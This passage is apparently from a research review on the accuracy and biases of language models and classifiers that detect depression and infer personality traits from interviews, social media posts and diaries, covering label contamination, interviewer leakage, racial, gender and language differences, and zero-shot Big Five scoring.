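*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The researchers recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each twice in one session. The first interview covered their life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression, and the researchers used the number of symptoms present as the label. They then gave a language model one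 of the two transcripts and asked it to judge each symptom.

GPT-4 Turbo's totals correlated .90 with the label when it worked from the symptom interview and .57 when it worked from the life history. Two other models showed a similar gap. The symptom interview contained people's answers to the same questions that produced the label, so the .90 doesn't show that the model can detect depression almost perfectly. Li and colleagues call this a "mirror" evaluation and argue that it tests whether a model can act as a second rater of the same interview.

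They then compared the models' estimates with the PHQ-9, a separate depression questionnaire that participants had filled in themselves. The symptom interview no longer had an advantage over the life history. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with PHQ-9 scores at .53 when based on the symptom interview and .55 when based on the life history.

The life-history result is impressive, since the symptom interview's own score correlated only .58 with the PHQ-9. But it doesn't purely test inference from indirect evidence, because the life-history interview included questions about sleep, eating and mental health, and some participants may have said outright that they had been depressed. Leaving out the sleep or appetite symptoms barely changed the results, but the researchers don't report results without the mental health questions. The model was also much worse at identifying particular symptoms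 than at ranking people by overall severity. When it marked a symptom as present in the life-history condition, it was right 37% of the time.

### What the interviewer's questions give away

More than half of the results that Fisher and colleagues collected came from one family of interviews, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. Its best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, has 189 interviews with an animated character called Ellie. A hidden human operator chose what Ellie said from 191 prepared prompts, and the labels came from the participants' PHQ-8 scores.

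Some researchers gave their models Ellie's side of the conversation as well as the participant's, hoping that her questions would help the models interpret the answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the questions affected the models in some other way. They trained one version of each model on only the participants' words and another on only Ellie's, then tested both on the same 35 interviews.

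They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each score is the average of separate scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. A model that represents interviews as a network of linked words scored .85 from the participants' words and .88 from Ellie's. Combining the two versions gave .90, then the highest reported score for this dataset from text alone. A BERT-based model scored .72 from the participants' words and .84 from Ellie's.

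So a model could identify most of the depressed participants without seeing anything they had said, because the operator reacted to their answers. Ellie might ask many people whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, but only those who said yes would hear "how long ago were you diagnosed" or "do you still go to therapy now". In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues reproduce, the model relied on just four of Ellie's questions, and the one asking about a diagnosis was not among them. When they trained the BERT-based model on only the first half of Ellie's side of each interview, before most of the follow-up questions came up, its score fell from .84 to .60.

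The small differences between these scores mean little. For the word-network model, the group scores behind .85, .88 and .90 are consistent with five, four and three mistakes among the 35 people. The main finding is that Ellie's questions work about as well as the participants' answers.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on more data, including ANDROIDS, a collection of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, and the separate DAIC-WOZ test set of 47 interviews. Earlier papers had mostly reported scores on the 35 development interviews, which researchers also use to choose between versions of a model.

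| Interviews and model | F1 from participant's words | F1 from interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, transformer | .79 | .98 |
| ANDROIDS, word network | .93 | .97 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set, transformer | .71 | .73 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set, word network | .85 | .88 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set, transformer | .68 | .53 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set, word network | .59 | .62 |

The Italian result may not come entirely from the interviewers' questions. ANDROIDS has no official transcripts, so the researchers treated all audio outside the participants' marked turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it automatically. They did the same for E-DAIC, a larger successor to DAIC-WOZ, and in one published excerpt from it the interviewer says "Thanks for watching!", which looks like a transcription error. If such errors were more common in one group's recordings, a model could have used them to tell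 the groups apart. The ANDROIDS interviewers also had instructions to say as little as possible, so it is harder to explain a score of .98 from their words by follow-up questions alone.

The last two rows of the table matter more for the field as a whole. On new interviews, the word-network model's score fell from .85 to .59 using participants' words and from .88 to .62 using the interviewer's. The researchers had tried several versions of each model and kept the one that did best on the development interviews, a practice that inflates reported scores. The transformer's score fell less with participants' words (.71 to .68), but its small advantage from using the interviewer's words disappeared. On the E-DAIC test set, the transformer again did better with the interviewer's words (.56) than with participants' (.40).

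Watawana and colleagues recommend that researchers isolate the participant's turns or develop tests that account for the interviewer's influence. Removing the interviewer's questions eliminates one shortcut, but the participants' answers remain, and an answer such as "a couple of years ago, yes" is a disclosure even without the question.

### Who is in the sample

Many studies compare clearly depressed patients with healthy volunteers. The Thai study, for example, had 40 of each. This design leaves out most people who would be hard to classify, such as those who are grieving, exhausted, anxious or mildly depressed.

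Detectors seem to do worse when the comparison group is also unwell. The model that flagged 75% of people without depression was used to distinguish depressed patients from patients with other psychiatric illnesses. In another study in Fisher and colleagues' review, ChatGPT was used to distinguish 64 people with depression from 75 with anxiety, based on their conversations with a chatbot about daily activities. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 54% for labeling everyone anxious. These are only two small studies, but they fit the finding that I-talk reflects general distress more than depression.

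Studies of social media posts have other limitations. Of the 47 that Cao and colleagues examined, about two-thirds used Twitter and more than 90% used English. Around 80% chose people or posts by convenience rather than at random from a defined population. Only 23% explicitly accounted for linguistic features such as negation.

### New platforms and later years

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that classifiers trained on some platforms were substantially less accurate on others. A detector that has learned how depression shows in writing should still work on another website. Harrigian and colleagues also found several confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well their models worked.

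Even datasets from a single platform can differ widely. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares three collections of Reddit posts that differ in the forums they cover, the length of time they span, and how their creators identified depressed users. A model trained on one such dataset can learn its peculiarities along with, or instead of, signs of depression.

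*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (Pall and Yadav, 2026) reports the largest recent drop in test scores. Pall and Yadav trained models on about 35,000 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The AUC was about .98 on further posts from the same collection, but fell to between .64 and .69 on Reddit comments and to about .60 on tweets. The models also remained far too confident. On tweets, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

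However, the labels changed along with the platform. The Reddit and Twitter datasets recorded emotions, so the researchers counted sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. A model that didn't label a sad tweet as depressed would be marked wrong, even though sadness alone doesn't indicate depression. The texts were also much shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the original collection. Because the platform, labels and text length all changed, the fall from .98 to .60 is weak evidence of the effect of platform alone.

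Further training on a few hundred labelled examples from each new platform raised the AUC by .216 on average, though some of the gain presumably came from learning the new definition of "depression".

Time can have a similar effect. *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (2023) describes a system that estimated the mental health of American counties from the posts of two million Twitter users. The paper cautions that the system would need new validation on other platforms, and even on Twitter after the company changed hands, because the content had noticeably changed. Moving between racial or language groups raises the same concern.

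### Facebook posts and medical records

A stronger test would use text that people wrote for their own reasons before they were diagnosed, and would take the depression label from a source other than that text. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*. They asked patients at an emergency department in an American city for access to their Facebook posts and medical records. They matched each of the 114 patients who had a recorded diagnosis of depression with five who did not, to approximate how common depression is in the population.

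For each depressed patient, the researchers used only posts from before the diagnosis first appeared in the record, and they used the same period for the matched patients. They measured how often the posts used particular words, two-word phrases and 200 topics, which were groups of words that a program had found tend to occur together. In cross-validation the AUC was .69. Among people who had posted enough, it was .72 using posts from the six months just before the diagnosis, and .62 using posts from a six-month window that ended three months before the diagnosis.

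An AUC of .69 corresponds to a correlation of about .33 for groups of equal size, little more than half the .605 in the 2026 review. It is still better than the AUC of about .57 from demographic information alone. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* extended the approach to 999 patients and 21 categories of illness. Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 categories, and depression was among the conditions it predicted best.

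Medical records are also imperfect labels. Doctors often miss depression, so some of the comparison patients were probably depressed. Some patients may have been diagnosed elsewhere before the diagnosis appeared in this hospital's records, and they could already have been writing about it on Facebook. People who see doctors frequently also have more chances to be diagnosed, and the topic most strongly associated with depression contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". The model may therefore have been detecting frequent patients as well as depressed ones.

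Eichstaedt and colleagues note that their model matched the records about as well as screening questionnaires had matched insurance records in an earlier study of older adults. This comparison supports the model, but it also suggests that the records are a rough guide to who is depressed.

Despite these problems, .69 to .72 is more believable than .86 as an estimate of how well a trained model can detect depression from several months or years of someone's personal posts. That range may be too high for other kinds of text, since the best classifier for ChatGPT histories reached only .591.

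### Better labels and better models

Researchers more optimistic about these detectors can reply that poor labels and old methods lower the scores. In the 2026 review, models that used clinicians' diagnoses as labels had an average correlation of .688, compared with .500 for those that used self-report questionnaires. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that better labels improve performance.

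Random error in the questionnaires can't explain most of that difference. With a label reliability of .84, correcting the .500 for random error raises it only to about .55. Another possible explanation is that the two groups of models used different kinds of text. In the review's list of studies, seven of the eight models with clinicians' labels used transcribed speech, mostly from clinical interviews, while all seven models with questionnaire labels used everyday writing such as messages, diaries and social media posts.

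Better model design can help depression detectors work on new datasets. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes detectors that must base their decisions, to varying degrees, on the symptoms in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. These detectors transferred between three social media datasets substantially better than a standard BERT-based model. This makes sense, because symptoms such as poor sleep and hopelessness are more consistent signs of depression across websites than a forum's slang.

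Li and colleagues also improved their life-history results by asking the language model how strong its evidence was and changing its least confident "yes" answers to "no". This raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the interview label from .57 to .64. The models they tested were all from 2023 or 2024, and the 2026 review included hardly any large language models, so current systems may well do better than either set of results suggests.

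The most reliable way to raise accuracy is to ask people how they are. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* distinguishes answers to specific questions from posts written for other reasons, and reports promising results from asking people to describe their depression or worry in their own words. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated .70 with the PHQ-9 scores of 963 people who had written about their depression over the past two weeks. For Facebook posts, the two papers cite correlations of .39 and .37 with depression scores. When an assistant is only helping with a cover letter, the user's text is more like the Facebook posts, unless the assistant asks how they have been feeling.

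## Differences between populations and languages

A depression detector can be reasonably accurate on average and nearly useless for some groups of people. One reason is confounding, in which the model responds to something that accompanies depression in the data, such as gender, age or dialect. Another is moderation, in which a marker is linked to depression in one group but not in another. Researchers can deal with confounding by balancing their samples, but a balanced sample doesn't make a marker useful for a group in which it has no link to depression.

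### Detecting gender instead of depression

*Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* reports that young people who wrote "I" more often to the counselling service krisenchat were more likely to have psychiatric symptoms. Gender may confound this link, because female users also wrote "I" more often than male users, and depression is more common among women.

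Suppose a researcher recruits 100 depressed patients, 80 of them women, and 100 healthy volunteers, 40 of them women. Suppose also that 60% of women and 30% of men write "I" often, whether or not they are depressed.

| People who write "I" often | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 48 of 80 | 24 of 40 |
| Men | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
| Everyone | 54 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

Within each gender, the marker is equally common in depressed and non-depressed people. Yet in the whole group, 54% of the depressed people have it, compared with 42% of the others. That difference gives an AUC of .56, about the same as for the real link between I-talk and depression. A screening tool based on the marker would find 60% of the depressed women but only 30% of the depressed men.

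Checking each gender separately reveals the problem. The real I-talk link passes this check, since Edwards and Holtzman found similar correlations for men and women.

Confounding is harder to spot in a trained model that uses thousands of features. In *Head versus heart*, the study of Facebook posts, BERT alone gave a correlation of .312, age and gender gave .253, and combining them gave only .321. Two unrelated sources would have given about .40 (√(.253² + .312²)), so much of what BERT picked up from the posts was probably age and gender. On these figures, the language added the equivalent of a correlation of about .20 beyond age and gender. A model that relies only on age and gender can still rank a whole population fairly well, but it can't tell which of two women of the same age is depressed.

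### Black and White Facebook users

The clearest evidence that the link between language and depression varies between populations comes from Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They recruited people in the United States who completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook status updates. They matched Black and White participants on age and gender, leaving 434 people in each group.

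Across the whole sample, people who were more depressed used "I" more often. When the researchers analyzed Black and White users separately, they found this link only among White users. Black users wrote "I" more overall, and their rates varied about as much as White users' rates, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why they showed no link. An earlier study by Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze had also found no link between depression and first-person pronouns ("I" and "we" combined) among people of color.

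Rai and colleagues also examined 23 topics that expressed negative emotion and were associated with depression. For five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, the association differed reliably by race and appeared only among White users. The self-criticism topic included "i'ma", an ordinary way of writing "I'm going to" in African American English, so a high score on that topic may partly reflect dialect. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups for the other 18 topics.

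They then trained models on one group at a time, using similar amounts of text, and tested each model on both groups. One set of models used words, phrases, LIWC categories and topics, and another used BERT embeddings. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with PHQ-9 scores.

| Model | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Word features, trained on White users | .392 | .132 |
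| Word features, trained on Black users | .204 | .126 |
| BERT, trained on White users | .347 | .104 |
| BERT, trained on Black users | .161 | .058 |

A correlation of .392 would mean correctly identifying which of two people was in the more depressed half of their group about 68% of the time, compared with about 56% for a correlation of .126.

Training on Black users' posts produced a correlation of .126, no better than training on White users' posts. This is the most important result in the table because it counts against the usual explanation for a model doing badly on a minority group, that its training data contained too few people from that group. With about 434 people in each group, and allowing only for sampling error, the true correlation could be between .03 and .22, still far below .392.

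Adding training data may therefore not be enough. The same amount of data produced much better results among White users, so balancing the dataset would not by itself close the gap. More data could still help, because 434 people is a small training set and depression may show in more varied ways in Black users' posts, which would take more examples to learn.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language at all, or that it may show in word categories they didn't examine, or in tone of voice and speed of speech. For I-talk, they suggest that White Americans tend to think of themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans combine this view with a second, more social one. They tested none of these explanations. The first explanation also seems too strong, given the 18 topics for which they found no reliable difference.

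The questionnaire might also work differently in the two groups. *Positive and Negative Affect More Concurrent among Blacks than Whites* reports that positive and negative feelings are related differently in Black and White Americans, which can bias comparisons of their mood scores. But random error in the PHQ-9 can't explain the gap. If its reliability is .84 among White users, it would have to be about .09 among Black users to reduce an equally accurate model's correlation to .126. A reliability that low would mean the scores for half the sample were almost pure noise.

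In a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that the result may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Status updates are public, and people who face both racism and the stigma of mental illness have more reason to keep their distress out of them. De Freitas also points out that the posts gave the models little context, that BERT was already dated, and that Black Americans differ greatly among themselves. If the public setting is the main problem, the gap should shrink when people speak privately.

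### Private speech and interviews

Two studies of speech fit De Freitas's argument. In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on transcripts of people answering an app's questions about subjects such as their home life and concerns. The speakers came from a mostly young population, and the model was tested on 3,078 new speakers from the same population, using the PHQ-8 as the label. The AUC was .829 for White speakers, .815 for African American speakers and .788 for Hispanic speakers. The two smaller groups had about 245 people each, so these differences could easily be chance. The AUC was almost identical for women (.827) and men (.825).

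A model can have similar AUCs for two groups but different error rates. At the reported cut-offs, the model correctly classified 75% of White speakers who were not depressed but only 63% of African American speakers who were not depressed.

Age made more difference. When Rutowski and colleagues tested the model on 161 people from a retirement community, the AUC fell from .828 to .761. Some of the drop may be because the older speakers' sessions were shorter, at about 450 words compared with 800. Among older speakers whose PHQ-8 scores stayed on the same side of the cut-off from week to week, the AUC was .82, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model transfers well. But this comparison is biased in the model's favor, because the younger test group took the PHQ-8 only once and still included people whose scores would have crossed the cut-off. All the researchers worked for Ellipsis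 Health, which collected the recordings.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared GPT-4o-mini with Mental-RoBERTa, an older kind of network, on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Mental-RoBERTa identified 39% of the depressed men and 53% of the depressed women. GPT-4o-mini, given one labelled example, identified 74% of the depressed men and 81% of the depressed women. However, only 38% of the men it flagged were depressed, compared with 67% of the women.

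GPT-4o-mini did best on African American participants, with a balanced accuracy of .84, compared with .69 for Hispanic and .66 for White participants. This is the opposite of the Facebook result, but the sample included only nine depressed African American and three depressed Hispanic participants. The paper describes the racial differences as highly significant, but the test compares 20 repeated runs on the same people. It shows that the model's answers were consistent, and gives little evidence of how well the model would do with other people.

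Junias and colleagues also tried to make Mental-RoBERTa fairer. One method penalised differences in error between racial groups during training. The resulting model identified between 98% and 100% of the depressed people in all three groups, but it flagged almost everybody, so balanced accuracy was below .58 in every group. A fairness score based only on the share of depressed people identified would be close to perfect for this model.

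These studies make it unlikely that depression is generally undetectable in Black Americans' language. They don't isolate the effect of privacy, because the speakers were also answering questions, some about their feelings or mental health.

### Languages that leave out "I"

Counting "I" makes less sense in languages that let speakers drop it. In Turkish, verb endings usually show who is acting, and the "my" in "my flatmate" (*ev arkadaşım*) is the suffix *-ım*. If the cover-letter message were in Turkish, a program that counts separate pronouns would miss this "my", the only first-person word in the last two sentences.

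Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* by counting 2,647 first-person verb forms as well as pronouns. They asked 445 adolescents at Turkish psychiatric clinics to complete 24 sentences with openings like "My mother…" and "I wish I…". The combined count rose when the adolescents wrote about themselves instead of their families, so it did measure self-reference. Its correlation with depressive symptoms was −.01, and with a sample this size even a true correlation of .10 is unlikely. Dropped pronouns therefore can't fully explain the lack of correlation. The task may also contribute, because the sentence openings largely determine whom the adolescents write about.

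Korean speakers also often omit "I". *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (Min, Yeum and colleagues, 2025) found no link between the use of "I" and the severity of depression in interviews with 92 Korean patients who had bipolar disorder. The researchers suggest that dropped pronouns may be one reason. But they machine-translated the transcripts into English before counting words, and English sentences usually need a subject. The translation program must have inferred many of the pronouns they counted, so the study can't show whether self-reference is related to depression in Korean.

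The link between depressive symptoms and first-person singular pronouns did appear in a small study in Shanghai, although Chinese speakers can also leave pronouns out. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, asked 61 students to describe their saddest and happiest memories. In the sad memories, these pronouns made up 5.7% of the words of students with depressive symptoms and 4.1% of the words of the others. The gap between the groups did not differ reliably between sad and happy memories, so the data don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that depressed people use more of these pronouns only in negative stories.

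Amorese, Cuciniello and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, also found the marker when they recorded 241 people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia talking about their past week. "I" words made up 5.6% of depressed speakers' words and 4.3% of other speakers' words, and the researchers report no reliable difference between countries in the size of this gap. The link can therefore hold even in a language like Italian, whose speakers routinely drop "I". However, the samples were not closely comparable. The Irish and Italian patients had diagnoses and were mostly middle-aged, while the Russians were students, aged about 17 on average, who had scored high on a questionnaire.

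The gap was around 0.7 standard deviations in both the Chinese and the European study, roughly three times what the large analyses of mostly English and German text imply. Clearly separated groups and small samples may have inflated it, as they may have in Tølbøll's meta-analysis.

Even where the marker works in several populations, each may need a different cut-off. "I" words averaged 7.5% of speech in Northern Ireland, 3.8% in Italy and 3.5% in Russia. A cut-off of 5.6%, the average for depressed speakers across the three countries, would flag the average speaker from Northern Ireland but not the average speaker from Italy or Russia.

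Negative emotion words were more consistently linked to depression across these studies. Their use correlated .35 with depressive symptoms among the Turkish adolescents, and it was also higher among more depressed people in the Korean, Chinese and European studies. In English-language research, though, emotion words have been less dependable than pronouns. The difference may be because people in all four studies were prompted to talk or write about their own lives, so they could say outright that they felt bad.

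### How language models judge depression in other languages

General-purpose language models' judgements can depend on the language of the text, even though the models don't need a separate word list for each language. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, translated English social media posts into Chinese and asked GPT-4o and Qwen3 to rate the writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. Accuracy was slightly lower in Chinese than in English (43% against 45% for GPT-4o, and 42% against 45% for Qwen3).

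Both models, however, underestimated severity more often in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The difference was largest for moderate and severe cases, so a system used to find people in trouble would miss more of them in Chinese, even though its overall accuracy looked nearly the same.

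Xu and Hu also found that both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese to questionnaires about mental illness, and suggest that the models learned these attitudes from Chinese text. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether the attitudes caused the lower severity ratings. The translation might have softened the posts, although a second translation system gave broadly similar results.

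Smaller models can lose much more accuracy than larger ones outside English. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) describes a test in which models read dialogues generated for two invented people and judged which was more severely depressed. All five models did best in English. GPT-4o-mini was right 95% of the time in English, 92% in Bengali and 86% in Mandarin, while a small Llama model fell from 84% in English to 45% in Bengali, which is no better than chance. Other models had written the dialogues, so some of the loss may come from poor Bengali text rather than poor judgement.

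Translated or generated text can't capture differences in how people describe depression. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients first reported bodily symptoms such as pain or poor sleep, compared with 13% of White Australian patients. A common explanation is that bodily complaints carry less stigma.

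Sakai and colleagues tested whether language models reflect this pattern by asking five of them to choose the most likely symptoms for a depressed person from one of six countries. The list had 14 symptoms, five of them bodily. With English prompts, only three of the 30 combinations of model and instructions matched the clinical pattern. The models mostly kept the same ranking whatever the person's nationality; several favoured fatigue and one favoured low mood. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the clinical pattern in half the combinations, but moved GPT-4o's answers further from it.

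It isn't clear that a model should match the pattern this closely. A model that assumed every Japanese user would express depression as tiredness would be applying a stereotype that many of them don't fit. A more useful test would give models real messages from people who mention only headaches and exhaustion, and check whether the models identify the depressed people in this group as often as they identify depressed people who write about sadness.

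## Reading personality from essays, posts and interviews

Personality should be easier to infer than depression in one respect, because traits change slowly, so last year's posts are still relevant. A general-purpose language model can score traits zero-shot, meaning with a few sentences of instructions and no scored examples.

### How zero-shot scoring works

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, used Facebook posts from 1,000 adults who had also completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. They took each person's 200 most recent status updates, which averaged 17 words, and split them into ten batches to stay within the model's input limit. They sent each batch to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an instruction that began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each. They ran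 every request three times and averaged the runs and batches to get five scores per person from each model, then correlated these with the questionnaire scores.

Researchers instruct the models in different ways. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani told the model to act as a social psychologist and score each trait from −0.5 to +0.5. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* describes a longer instruction that lists narrower aspects of each trait, such as order and self-discipline for conscientiousness. Some researchers ask the model to reason in writing before scoring, and others ask it to answer a questionnaire as the writer would.

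### Accuracy on Facebook posts

The correlations averaged .27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4 (.29 overall). At a correlation of .29, a model can identify which of two users is in the more extraverted half of the group about 63% of the time. Peters and Matz compare these results with an earlier model trained specifically on Facebook posts and questionnaire scores, which averaged .37. The general-purpose models came fairly close without such training and achieved much of their accuracy with only 20 posts, or about 340 words.

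The models' scores were closer to the questionnaire scores for women than for men on several traits. GPT-3.5 was also less accurate for older users on openness and conscientiousness but more accurate for them on agreeableness, while GPT-4 showed no such age differences. However, the correlations within each gender and age group did not differ reliably, so the models could rank men about as well as women.

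Agreeableness shows how this can happen. The test statistics Peters and Matz report imply that women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did, but both models rated women about 0.9 standard deviations more agreeable than men. The models may have applied a stereotype, or women may simply write more warmly on Facebook. Either way, an employer who used these scores to compare male and female applicants would be badly misled.

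### Consistency and validity

Like LIWC, a language model can give consistent scores that are wrong. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, measured both consistency and validity (whether the score reflects the trait) for 1,214 Italian Facebook users. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o two years of each person's posts, one year at a time, and repeated every request ten times. Gemini's agreeableness scores were almost identical from run to run, with a consistency of .98 out of 1, but they correlated with the users' own agreeableness scores at no more than .14.

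The two models also agreed with each other far more than with the users' self-reports. Averaged over both years, the correlation between the models ranged from .58 for neuroticism to .83 for extraversion. The correlation between their combined scores and the self-reports ranged from .13 to .23 for the same two traits. A matching answer from a second model is therefore weak confirmation, because both may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same posts.

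*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Piastra and Catellani found correlations of about .25 to .40 between ChatGPT-4's scores and the writers' actual traits, and that the model's stated confidence in each score was a poor guide to how accurate the score was.

### Two recent results that disagree

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), in which seven commercial models scored people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as several benchmarks did, including models trained for the purpose and ratings by other people. If the agreement between self-ratings and other people's ratings was similar to the figures from Connelly and Ones, the models' correlations with self-reports were probably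 around .3 to .5. The average of all seven models agreed with self-reports best, and the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* suggests that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family. It also notes that the study did not directly compare the models with friends or family. The benchmark for human judges came from other research on different people. The study had just over 160 participants.

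Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, describe the diary method in more detail, although they measured psychological problems instead of the Big Five. Each day for about two weeks, 108 people spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event out loud. The recordings averaged 120 words, so a typical participant supplied about 1,800 words. Six models received the transcripts and the instruction "Respond as if you are the participant", then rated five kinds of problem from 0 to 100.

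The models' averaged ratings had a mean correlation of .42 with people's own reports across the five problems. The correlation was highest for negative emotion, at .61. This test was easier than most because people rated themselves on the same days they recorded their diaries. The statistical method also corrects for the limited number of days from each person, which makes .42 somewhat higher than a simple correlation would be.

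Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*. They used interviews with 555 American adults, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students. Interviewers asked people about what they had done the day before, a difficult situation in their lives and how they were coping with it, and recent good and bad events. The analysis covered the 518 people who had completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, with two questions for each trait.

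None of the four models tested had a correlation above .25 for any trait. The table compares two of them with the Facebook results, using figures from the paper's *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025).

| Trait | Facebook posts, GPT-4 | Italian Facebook posts, two models averaged | Interviews, GPT-4.1 mini | Interviews, GPT-5 mini |
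|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .33 | .20 | .02 | .01 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .17 | .25 | .20 |
| Extraversion | .32 | .23 | .04 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | .32 | .14 | .13 | .06 |
| Neuroticism | .29 | .13 | .07 | .02 |

Extraversion is usually among the easiest traits to infer from social media, but in the interviews, GPT-5 mini's extraversion scores had a slight negative correlation with self-reports. GPT-4.1 mini's extraversion scores had a consistency of .97 across three runs on a subset of the interviews, but their correlation with self-reports was only .04.

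In an interview, one student described a week of sorority recruitment, with long days of meeting people, group photos and dinners. GPT-5 mini rated her extraversion 4.5 out of 5, citing her frequent socialising and talkativeness, but she had rated herself 2. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model mistook an unusually social week for a lasting trait. Many human readers would probably have made the same mistake.

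### Why the results might differ

The amount of text doesn't explain the gap. The interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words, more than a typical participant supplied in two weeks of diaries. Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 mini shortened transcripts. With the first 100 words, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 words, the highest were about .22, and the full interviews brought no consistent improvement. (The cover-letter message has 32 words.)

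The number of occasions may matter more than the number of words. Two weeks of diaries include good and bad days, and averaging over them should reduce the effect of any one day. A single interview about a recent crisis makes it harder for a model to separate someone's personality from their situation. But this can't be the full explanation, because Wright and colleagues also reported good agreement from streams of thought, which people seem to have recorded in a laboratory.

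Another possibility is that the questions constrained what people said. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) suggest this as a reason their results were weaker than those of Wright and colleagues. If everyone in a group describes life with the same illness, much of the text will be about the illness. But the diary question was also fairly specific, asking what had happened, who was there, how the person had behaved and how they had felt.

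Answers to questions about other topics can also be useful for inferring personality. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, had models score personality from 133 people's conversations with a chatbot about their career interests. The scores agreed with self-reports roughly as well as scores based on answers to questions designed to measure personality.

Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words from the early interview transcripts before scoring them, which might have explained some of the results. Standard lists of such words include "I", "am" and "not", so "I am not lazy" would become "lazy". Restoring the text did not help. For the 2026 paper, they gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts in conversational form, with the interviewers' questions, and the correlation was .16 for conscientiousness and between −.09 and .07 for the other four traits.

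The short questionnaire also explains only part of the gap. The internal consistency of its scales ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. Correcting for low consistency raises GPT-4.1 mini's correlation for conscientiousness from .25 to about .30, but correlations near zero stay near zero. The Italian Facebook study also used a ten-item questionnaire with low internal consistency, yet its combined scores had small positive correlations for every trait. Correction raised them to between .18 and .31, much closer to Peters and Matz's results with 100 items.

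Averaging more models would not have rescued the interview results either. If k models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is c, then

r of the average = r of one model × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

In the Italian study, the agreement between the two models, c, was .83 for extraversion. The formula predicts that averaging the two models would multiply the correlation by about 1.05, from about .215 to .225. Marengo and colleagues report .23. In the interview study, agreement between three of the models averaged about .65 across the five traits. Averaging seven models that agree this closely would multiply the correlation by 1.19, which would raise GPT-4.1 mini's average correlation across the five traits from .10 to only .12.

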